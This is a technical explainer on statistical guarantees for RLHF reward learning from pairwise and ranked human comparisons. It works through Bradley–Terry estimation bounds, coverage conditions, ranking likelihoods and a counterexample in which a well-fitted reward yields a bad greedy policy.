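# Statistical guarantees for learning rewards and policies from human preference comparisons

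## What would it mean to guarantee that a reward has been learned from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or any other system that chooses actions, on people's preferences between samples of its behaviour. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 is the standard example. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations written by people. Annotators then compare responses from existing models, the developers fit a reward (a numerical score for responses) to those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model towards responses with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) argues that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

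Nobody ever observes the reward. Annotators report only which response they prefer, their reports are noisy, and the trained model later writes responses that no annotator saw. A statistical guarantee is a theorem about how wrong the result can be. Under assumptions about how people choose and how the data were generated, it bounds some error with high probability after n comparisons, and what it guarantees depends heavily on which error it bounds.

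### The data and the fitted reward

Liu and colleagues take a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. This comparison gives one data point, which consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a choice. It doesn't include a score or show how strongly the annotator felt.

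To get from choices to rewards, nearly all of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the reward gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At a gap of 0, each response wins half the time. The better response wins 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3. The model also fixes the unit of reward, since a gap of 1 means odds of 73 to 27. Some theorems allow another increasing function in place of $\sigma$, and any function in this role is called a link function.

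Fitting is by maximum likelihood. Write $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the other. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward, within some chosen class, that maximizes

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

The simplest class is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers. Maximum likelihood is then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. For a language model, $\phi$ can be the network's internal representation, which has 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Practitioners usually replace the model's output layer with a single scalar output and train the whole network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*,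 instead hold $\phi$ fixed and fit only $\theta$ to simplify the analysis.

### Only reward gaps can be learned

Take any reward $r$ and add to it a quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The gap between two responses to the same prompt becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so every comparison keeps its probability and every dataset keeps its likelihood. No amount of data can separate the two rewards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out an awkward consequence: the expected reward of a policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) moves by the average of $c(x)$, so its level is not learnable either. The difference in expected reward between two policies on the same prompts does not move. Sensible guarantees bound such differences, and several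 algorithms subtract the reward of some fixed policy before they optimize anything.

Learning even the gaps between rewards requires comparisons that connect the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) recalls the classical condition that, for a fixed, finite set of items, the data determine all rewards up to one common constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected. This means that a chain leads from any item to any other, with each item in the chain having beaten the next at least once. If an item has never lost, the condition fails, and the item's fitted reward grows without bound unless the reward class is bounded. In RLHF, most prompt–response pairs are unique, so the condition fails for individual responses. Responses must instead be connected through shared features, and the fitted gap between two responses is meaningful only where similar training comparisons connect them.

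The other standing assumption is realizability, which means that the true reward belongs to the class that the algorithm fits. Shifts make this a little easier to satisfy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version, in which the true reward is a member of the class plus an arbitrary function of the prompt.

Realizability also assumes that a true Bradley–Terry reward exists. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70 to 30. No reward can reproduce that cycle. If the three responses are sampled equally often, the best fit gives them equal rewards; if C is very rare, the best fit puts A about 0.85 above B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of the sampled responses. More data then brings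 the estimate closer to a reward that depends partly on how the data collector chose to sample responses.

### One step or many, fixed data or fresh

Most analyses of language models use a one-step setting called a contextual bandit. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action. Zhu and colleagues start from this setting because InstructGPT's annotators ranked responses to the current prompt alone.

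The many-step setting is a Markov decision process. A system in some state takes an action, the environment moves it to a new state with some probability, and this repeats for $H$ steps. The resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one run of a robot, is a trajectory. Annotators compare two whole trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry probability applies to the difference between their total rewards, so each choice gives information about $H$ actions at once. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward be any function of the trajectory, even one that is not a sum of rewards for each step. The shift problem remains, because a comparison of trajectories determines only the difference between their total rewards (*OPRIDE*, 2026).

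Theorems also differ in where the comparisons come from. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed in advance. In online learning, the current policy repeatedly writes new responses, annotators compare them, and the learner updates. Online results usually bound regret, the total shortfall in reward over all rounds, whereas offline results bound the shortfall of the final policy. *OPRIDE* is a hybrid that starts from $N$ stored, unlabelled trajectories and requests $K$ comparisons among them. Its bound has one term that shrinks as $N$ grows and another that shrinks as $K$ grows. $K$ matters most when human judgement is the main expense.

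### What fine-tuning does with the reward

A developer who has fitted a reward seldom maximizes it outright, because the policy might drift into responses where the fit is poor. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after training on demonstrations:

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

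The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price. This objective has an exact maximizer,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Add $c(x)$ to the reward and both the numerator and $Z(x)$ grow by the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. So fine-tuning needs only the reward gaps, and the gaps are what comparisons can in principle supply. The same formula, solved for $r$, is the starting point of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

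### Four errors that a guarantee might bound

Parameter error is the distance between the fitted $\hat\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$. Zhu and colleagues measure it in a norm weighted by the data. The square of this norm is the average squared error in the reward gap over the pairs that annotators compared, so error in directions that the comparisons don't cover adds nothing to it.

Preference-prediction error is the average difference between the true and predicted choice probabilities on new pairs of the same kind. Ranking error is the share of pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order. Most reward-model benchmarks report its complement, accuracy. Users of the trained model care about suboptimality, which is the true expected reward of the best policy, or another comparison policy, minus that of the learned policy.

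These can differ even for a prompt with only three possible responses. Let the true rewards be 1 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C. The reference policy produces A and B about equally often and C once in 20,000 responses. Annotators compare pairs of different responses, so about one comparison in 10,000 is between C and A, and about one in 10,000 is between C and B. Suppose the fitted reward is correct for A and B but is 2 for C.

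| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Parameter error, weighted by the data | 0.07 |
| Preference-prediction error | 0.00015 |
| Ranking error | 0.02% of pairs |
| Suboptimality of the policy that picks the highest fitted reward | 4 |

This reward model does extremely well on the measures in the top three rows, but the policy that maximizes it always answers C and loses 4, which is the full gap between the best and worst responses.

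Maximum likelihood can easily produce this fitted reward. About four in five datasets of 1,000 comparisons don't include C, and the likelihood then doesn't depend on C's reward, so a value of 2 maximizes it just as well as the true −3. The KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The fine-tuned policy produces C in 0.02% of its responses with $\beta = 1$, but in 69% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The failure is possible because the error is averaged over the compared pairs. If every gap, including those that involve C, were accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the top-scoring response could be at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, and more comparisons of the same kind help only at the rate at which C appears in them. Theorists address the problem with coverage conditions on the data and pessimism about poorly covered responses.

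Ranking error also ignores the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. A learned reward that turns a true gap of 0.1 into a gap of 3 still orders the pair correctly, even though it predicts that people will prefer the better response 95% of the time when the true figure is 52%. Turning a gap of 0.02 into −0.02 counts as an error, even though picking the worse response loses only 0.02 in true reward. The choice of test pairs matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those the policy writes during training. The empirical results are mixed, roughly as one would expect. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores strongly predicted results for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Results for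 full RLHF training also depended on whether the policy and the reward model descended from the same base model.

### How to read a bound

Zhan and colleagues proved a bound on suboptimality whose shape recurs throughout the literature. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C \cdot \kappa \cdot \sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is the true expected reward, with no KL term, and $c$ is a problem-independent constant. The left side is the shortfall of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ against a target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, which may be the optimal policy or a weaker one.

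The number of comparisons $n$ appears under a square root, so halving the error takes four times the data. $\mathcal{N}$ counts the effectively different preference models in the class. It enters only through its logarithm, which for linear rewards is roughly the number of features $d$. The failure probability $\delta$ also enters through a logarithm, so high confidence requires few extra comparisons.

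The curvature constant $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps. It is at least 4 under Bradley–Terry and grows exponentially with the largest gap. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how wrong a candidate reward can be about the target policy with how wrong it is on the compared pairs. In the example above, this coefficient would be very large for a target policy that wrote response C.

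Solving for $n$ gives a sample complexity of about $C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which is the number of comparisons that brings the shortfall below $\varepsilon$. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles this number, while doubling $C$ or $\kappa$ quadruples it. A bound with a $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate can still be useless if $C$ or $\kappa$ is enormous, so these constants are worth checking before the rate.

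The formula omits some difficulties. The theorem assumes that the learner can find $\hat\pi$, which Zhan and colleagues concede is computationally hard in general. Ordinary training can also be difficult. Razin and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training is slow whenever the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the initial policy is likely to produce. This can happen even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Their result concerns training time and assumes exact gradients with no sampling noise, so more comparisons alone would not fix the problem.

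### Where the theory came from

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits a 1957 paper with the first results on identifiability and large-sample behaviour for paired comparisons. Later work showed that $N$ players can be rated consistently from on the order of $N\log^3 N$ games. These theorems concern tournaments, where each player has a separate rating and plays repeatedly. A reward model has to score every prompt and response with one function, so the theorems do not apply directly.

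Computer scientists meanwhile studied dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees which one wins. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups extended the analysis to preference-based reinforcement learning with many steps, first for small finite problems and then for linear and more general function classes. Almost all of this work studied online learning and measured regret. InstructGPT's developers instead fitted a reward by maximum likelihood to comparisons they had already collected, then optimized a policy against it. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues analysed this procedure for linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues extended the guarantees to general reward classes later that year, and knew of no other theoretical guarantee for the offline problem.

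## How many comparisons does it take to learn a linear reward?

The number of comparisons needed to learn a linear reward with $d$ features grows in proportion to $d$ and to the inverse square of the tolerated error. Zhu and colleagues proved this for the maximum likelihood estimate in their Lemma 3.1, and an older argument shows that no other method can beat that rate. The lemma bounds only the average error over the pairs that annotators compared, and the error in a particular reward gap can be several times larger.

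### The bound

Write $z_i$ for the features of the first response in comparison $i$ minus the features of the second. Under a parameter $\theta$, the reward gap in that comparison is $\langle\theta, z_i\rangle$. The data covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top,$$

and for a parameter error $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ it gives the norm

$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma_D \Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \langle \Delta, z_i\rangle^2,$$

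which is the average squared error in the reward gap over the compared pairs.

Suppose that every feature vector has length at most $L$, that the true parameter has length at most $B$, and that the MLE searches only among parameters of length at most $B$. Then for any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

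Here $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps, so $1/\gamma$ is the curvature constant $\kappa$. If the largest possible gap is $G$, then

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}}.$$

The regularization term $\lambda$ is small and matters only when the comparisons leave some direction of feature space uncovered. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting it to about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2 n B^2)$, which makes the two terms under the root equal.

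The printed lemma uses $LB$ in place of $G$, which is too small. Each reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, so two rewards can differ by as much as $2LB$. The proof in the paper's appendix and Theorem 4.2 both use $2LB$. The error matters because for large rewards the correct $\kappa$ is roughly the square of the printed one. Stating the bound in terms of $G$ avoids the error and gives a better constant whenever the actual gaps are smaller than $2LB$.

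The lemma leaves $C$ unspecified, but large-sample theory lets us calculate roughly how many comparisons are needed. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information in one comparison, a measure of how precisely it determines the parameter, as $p(1-p)\,z z^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of the choice. When most choices are close to even, $p(1-p)$ is about 1/4 and the average squared gap error is about $4d/n$. A typical error of 0.1 then takes about 1,200 comparisons with 3 features and about 1.6 million with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. Allowing a typical error of 0.5 for LLaMA 7B reduces the number to about 66,000, but an error that large is enough to predict a 62% preference where people are indifferent.

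### Why the bound holds

The proof compares two quantities, the curvature of the log-likelihood and the size of its gradient at the true parameter. Let $f(\theta)$ be the negative log-likelihood divided by $n$, which the MLE minimizes. Its second derivative is

$$\nabla^2 f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\, z_i z_i^\top .$$

Each slope $\sigma'$ is at least $\gamma$, so $f$ curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola in the data norm:

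$$f(\hat\theta) \;\ge\; f(\theta^*) + \langle \nabla f(\theta^*), \Delta\rangle + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 .$$

This step requires the bound $B$ on $\theta$ because the curvature must hold everywhere between the true parameter and the estimate, and the logistic function eventually goes flat if $\theta$ can grow without limit.

At the true parameter, the gradient is pure noise. It equals $-\frac1n\sum_i V_i z_i$, where $V_i$ is the annotator's choice (1 for the first response, 0 for the second) minus the true probability of choosing the first, so it has mean zero. When $\lambda = 0$, which simplifies the calculation, the gradient's squared norm under $\Sigma_D^{-1}$ is $1/n$ times the squared length of the noise vector $(V_1,\dots,V_n)$ after projection onto a $d$-dimensional subspace. The full vector can have an expected squared length of $n/4$, but after projection this is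 at most $d/4$. Most of the noise in people's choices therefore doesn't affect the estimate, because no linear reward could fit it. The expected squared norm of the gradient is thus at most $d/(4n)$, and a standard concentration inequality gives a high-probability bound of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$.

Now combine the two. The MLE minimizes $f$, so $f(\hat\theta)\le f(\theta^*)$, and therefore

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 \;\le\; -\langle \nabla f(\theta^*),\Delta\rangle \;\le\; \|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}.$$

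Dividing both sides by $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}$ gives an error of order $\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. If $\Sigma_D$ is not invertible, adding $\lambda I$ makes it invertible but introduces the term $\lambda B^2$, because two parameters of length at most $B$ can be as far as $2B$ apart.

The argument works for any distribution of prompts and responses, as long as the pairs were fixed before anyone judged them and the judgements are independent. If a developer chooses each new pair based on earlier answers, the noise needs a different analysis.

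### A small average error can hide a large one

Suppose annotators compare three equally good responses, each with its own coordinate: A with B 900 times, and B with C 100 times. For one pair compared $m$ times with even odds, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is $2/\sqrt{m}$, which gives 0.07 for A–B and 0.20 for B–C. Nobody compared A with C, so the estimate of that gap is the sum of the other two estimates, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Its standard error is 0.21, about three times that of A–B.

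The data norm barely registers this. The average squared gap error is $0.9 \times 0.0044 + 0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.008$, or a typical error of 0.09. That agrees with $4d/n$ once $d$ is 2, since shifting all three rewards together changes nothing and leaves two free parameters. The figure stays at 0.09 however one divides 1,000 comparisons among the pairs, provided that they still connect all three responses:

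| A–B, B–C and A–C comparisons | Standard error of A–B | Standard error of A–C | Typical error over compared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980, 20, 0 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 900, 100, 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 500, 500, 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 333, 333, 334 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

For a general linear reward, let $v$ be the feature difference between any two responses. The error in their reward gap satisfies

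$$|\langle \Delta, v\rangle| \;\le\; \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}v}\;\cdot\;\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D}.$$

The factor $v^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}v$ is large when few comparisons varied in the direction $v$. In the 900-and-100 case, it is 1.1 for A–B and 11.1 for A–C. The same happens with the features of a language model. If annotators nearly always saw two answers of similar length, the comparisons hardly constrain the coefficient on length, even when the fitted reward predicts the annotators' choices very well. A policy guarantee based on the lemma therefore needs an additional coverage condition, and Zhu and colleagues also had to change how the policy is chosen.

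Comparing responses in a chain is especially inefficient. Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons among 11 equally good responses, split evenly among the pairs they compare. If they compare each response only with the next one in a line, the estimated reward gap between the two ends has a standard error of 0.63. If they compare every response with one central response, the standard error of the gap between any two of the others is 0.28. If they compare all 55 pairs, the standard error for any two responses is 0.20.

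*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how estimation error grows with the number of items $d$ when each item has a separate score. With $n$ comparisons, the total squared error across all scores is of order $d^2/n$ if annotators compare all pairs, or compare every item with one central item. If the items form a line and each is compared only with its neighbors, the worst-case total is between order $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$. Shah and colleagues conjectured an exact formula that would close such gaps, but *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) still described the known characterizations as "not sharp in general".

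Shah and colleagues also tested different comparison patterns with people, using 140 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of three tasks. The tasks involved the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and comparing along a line gave the largest, broadly as predicted. The researchers could check these estimates against true values, which preference data for a language model don't provide.

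### No method can beat the rate

For a single pair, even a cleverer estimator could not get by with far fewer comparisons. With a reward gap of 0, each option is preferred 50% of the time, and with a gap of 0.1, the better option is preferred 52.5% of the time. It takes about 1,600 comparisons for that difference to equal two standard errors.

Shah and colleagues extended this reasoning to $d$ unknown scores. They construct a set of possible score vectors that are far enough apart that mistaking one for another causes a meaningful error, but too close together for $n$ comparisons to reliably distinguish.

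1. Start from a set of strings of $d$ zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least a fixed fraction of places. Coding theory guarantees a set whose size grows exponentially in $d$.
2. Convert each string into a vector of scores, stretched so that any two vectors lie at a distance of order $\rho$ in the data norm. The stretching is necessary because some directions receive fewer comparisons than others, and the candidates have to be equally hard to separate in all of them.
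3. Bound how different the resulting datasets would look. The KL divergence between the datasets from any two candidates is at most of order $n\rho^2$, for rewards of bounded size.
4. Apply Fano's inequality. Picking the right candidate out of exponentially many takes information of order $d$, so if $n\rho^2$ is a small fraction of $d$, every method will often pick wrongly.

An estimator with an error much smaller than $\rho$ would identify the right candidate, which step 4 rules out. Setting $\rho^2$ to a small multiple of $d/n$ shows that the worst-case squared error of any estimator is at least of order $d/n$. The argument requires $n$ to be large enough that every candidate satisfies the limit on the size of the scores.

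Zhu and colleagues replaced separate scores with arbitrary features in the upper bound, and they note that a similar lower-bound argument shows their lemma to be optimal. That holds for $d$ and $n$ but not for the size of the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lower bound of Shah and colleagues falls in proportion to $1/\kappa$ as the largest gap grows, while their upper bound rises. The two bounds match "up to constant factors" only if one treats the largest gap as a constant.

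Shah and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise and evenly spread measurements, the error depends on the number of items and the number of judgements in the same way for comparisons and numeric ratings, even though a comparison yields at most one bit. Only the constant differs, and it depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is. They measured that noise in seven Mechanical Turk tasks with 100 workers each. Turning numeric ratings into orderings produced more errors than asking for comparisons directly in six of the seven tasks. For circle areas, the error rate was 17% with ratings and 6% with comparisons. The exception was product taglines, where it was 42% with ratings and 44% with comparisons. Comparisons were also faster in every task. These results remove the simplest objection to comparisons, that they throw away most of what the annotator knows, although none of the tasks involved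 judging long answers from a language model.

### Rankings of several responses

InstructGPT's annotators didn't compare two responses at a time. They ranked $K$ of them. The usual model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ is

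$$\prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(x,y_k)}}.$$

With $K=2$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. For rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the correct ranking has probability $0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$.

A developer can maximize this full likelihood, but InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model as if every pair were a separate comparison. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robots from the rankings of a vision-language model, notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, it must also place A above C, so the third pair adds no information, but the split likelihood still counts it in full. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, whereas three independent comparisons among A, B and C, each equally likely to go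 either way, would form one a quarter of the time.

Splitting a ranking into pairs is still a valid way to estimate the reward. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the order of any two responses follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, regardless of what else was in the ranking. With unlimited data, the true reward therefore also maximizes the likelihood computed from the pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this remains true for nonlinear rewards.

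Their error bounds for the two methods point in an odd direction. Let $n$ now count rankings, and let $\Sigma_D$ average over all the pairs within each ranking. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{splitting: } C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \text{full likelihood: } C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_K^2\, n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is as before and $\gamma_K = e^{-4LB}$, which is smaller still. Taken literally, the factor $K^4$ means that the full likelihood needs 256 times as many rankings when $K=4$. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis, and they are surely right. The bound for splitting is loose as well, since it is identical for a ranking of nine responses and for a single comparison.

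The printed proof for the full likelihood also has a faulty step. It drops the projection onto $d$ dimensions and then treats the squared length of the whole noise vector as order $d$, but that vector has $nK(K-1)/2$ entries and its squared length grows with $n$. Keeping the projection, as in the pairwise proof, fixes the argument and gives the same $K^4$.

Asymptotic theory gives a clearer comparison. As $n$ grows, the errors of both methods become normally distributed around zero. The full likelihood reaches the smallest variance possible for a regular estimator, the inverse of the Fisher information. Splitting maximizes something that is not the likelihood of the data, so its variance is generally larger. Zhu and colleagues write down both variances without evaluating them. When all $K$ responses are equally good, one can work them out by hand for any features, and express the value of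 one ranking as a number of independent comparisons:

| $K$ | Pairs in the ranking | Annotator names only the best | Full ranking, split into pairs | Full ranking, full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

So using the full likelihood takes about 6% fewer rankings at $K=4$ and about 12% fewer at $K=9$ than splitting them into pairs, which is a useful but small improvement. A larger practical danger of splitting is overconfidence, because treating the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent makes the reported standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.8.

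The column for naming only the best response is consistent with an earlier theorem by Shah and colleagues, which shows that when annotators pick one winner from a small group, the group's size changes only the constant in front of $d/n$. In the equal-reward case, picking a winner is worth at most two comparisons, however large the group.

The simulations in Section 7 of the paper by Zhu and colleagues agree with the theory. They drew the features and the true parameter from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and fitted both estimators to between 10 and 500 rankings, with $K=4$ and $K=9$. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin at $K=9$. The paper reports the errors only as curves, and this three-feature problem is much easier than fitting a reward model with thousands of features. The simulations therefore confirm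 the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size in practice.

Another experiment tested Lemma 3.1 itself on an artificial problem with four actions, running 100 trials at each sample size. The error in the data norm fell as predicted, but the policy that maximized the fitted reward stayed bad.

These calculations leave out how hard it is for people to compare many items at once. Both theoretical papers keep $K$ small for this reason, and both cite a recommendation of at most seven. Shah and colleagues add that judgements get noisier as the number of options rises, in which case a ranking of nine would be worth less than 12 comparisons. It is also hard to choose which responses to show the annotator, because the number of possible groups of $K$ grows very quickly. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) develops a randomized algorithm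 that selects informative groups without searching through all of them.

### Thousands of features, and features that move

The factor $d$ matters a great deal when there are 4,096 or more features. If there are fewer comparisons than features and the feature differences are linearly independent, some linear reward fits every choice, including the noisy ones. The likelihood then keeps rising as that reward is scaled up, and only the limit $B$ stops the increase. Lemma 3.1 still holds here but is useless, because its error bound exceeds the largest possible error.

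The proof does contain a partial remedy. It bounds the noise in the gradient by $d/n$, but the quantity that actually appears is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda},$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_D$, that is, the amounts by which the compared responses vary along $d$ perpendicular directions. A direction with $\mu_j$ far above $\lambda$ counts as one feature. One with $\mu_j$ equal to a hundredth of $\lambda$ counts as a hundredth of a feature. If most of the variation lies in a few hundred directions, the effective number of features could be a few hundred rather than 4,096, at the price of the $\lambda B^2$ term. Zhu and colleagues do suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. They offer no measurement of it, and a curved surface of low dimension can still spread over many linear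 directions.

Recent statistical work imposes structure more explicitly. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes a reward model that depends on who is judging, $r = v^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$, where $v$ holds facts about the annotator and $\Theta$ is a low-rank matrix. With 10 annotator facts and 4,096 features, an unrestricted $\Theta$ has 40,960 free parameters, while a rank-2 $\Theta$ has about 8,200. The survey also covers work from 2024 to 2026 on confidence intervals for comparison models with covariates, and suggests using debiasing methods from high-dimensional statistics to construct intervals for reward gaps. A developer could use these intervals to see how uncertain a particular gap is, which can't be read from the data norm. Liu and colleagues caution that much of this theory concerns a fixed collection of items with fixed scores, whereas a language model keeps generating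 new responses to new prompts.

All of these results assume fixed features, whereas developers usually train the features along with $\theta$. With fixed features, the true reward must be linear in whatever features the network had before it was trained on comparisons, which is a strong form of realizability. Training the features makes both them and $\Sigma_D$ depend on the annotators' answers, so the proofs can no longer treat the noise as independent of the feature differences. Zhu and colleagues list a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features as an open problem.

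## Why can an accurately estimated reward still yield a bad policy?

A policy that maximizes a fitted reward picks the responses that score highest, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the fit overestimates its reward. Rarely compared responses have the largest errors, so they get the highest score far more often than they should. Suppose ten responses are equally good, and the errors in their fitted rewards are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine of them and 2 for the tenth. The tenth then gets the highest score 47% of the time. Even if its true reward is 1 below the others, it gets the highest score 28% of the time.

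The shortfall of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ against the best policy $\pi^*$ has three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*].$$

The middle term is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat r$. The first term is the amount by which $\hat r$ underestimates the value of $\pi^*$, which doesn't depend on the data. The last term is the amount by which $\hat r$ overestimates the value of the learned policy $\hat\pi$. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this last term is hard to control, because the errors in $\hat r$ and the choice of $\hat\pi$ both depend on the same dataset. The errors don't average out, because maximization favours responses whose reward is overestimated.

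### Four actions and one unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues construct a counterexample in Theorem 3.9 with one prompt, four possible actions and a three-dimensional parameter, $\theta^* = (-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. Annotators compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the remaining one. No comparison includes $a_4$, the best action.

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ | Fitted reward if $a_3$ beats $a_2$ |
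|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The fitted rewards in the table are for large $n$, when the many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ have brought the estimate of the second coordinate of $\theta$ close to 0.1. Only the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ gives information about the first coordinate, so the MLE moves that coordinate in the direction of the winner as far as the length limit $B=2$ allows. The worse action, $a_2$, wins this comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the greedy policy, which maximizes the fitted reward, chooses $a_1$ and loses 1.

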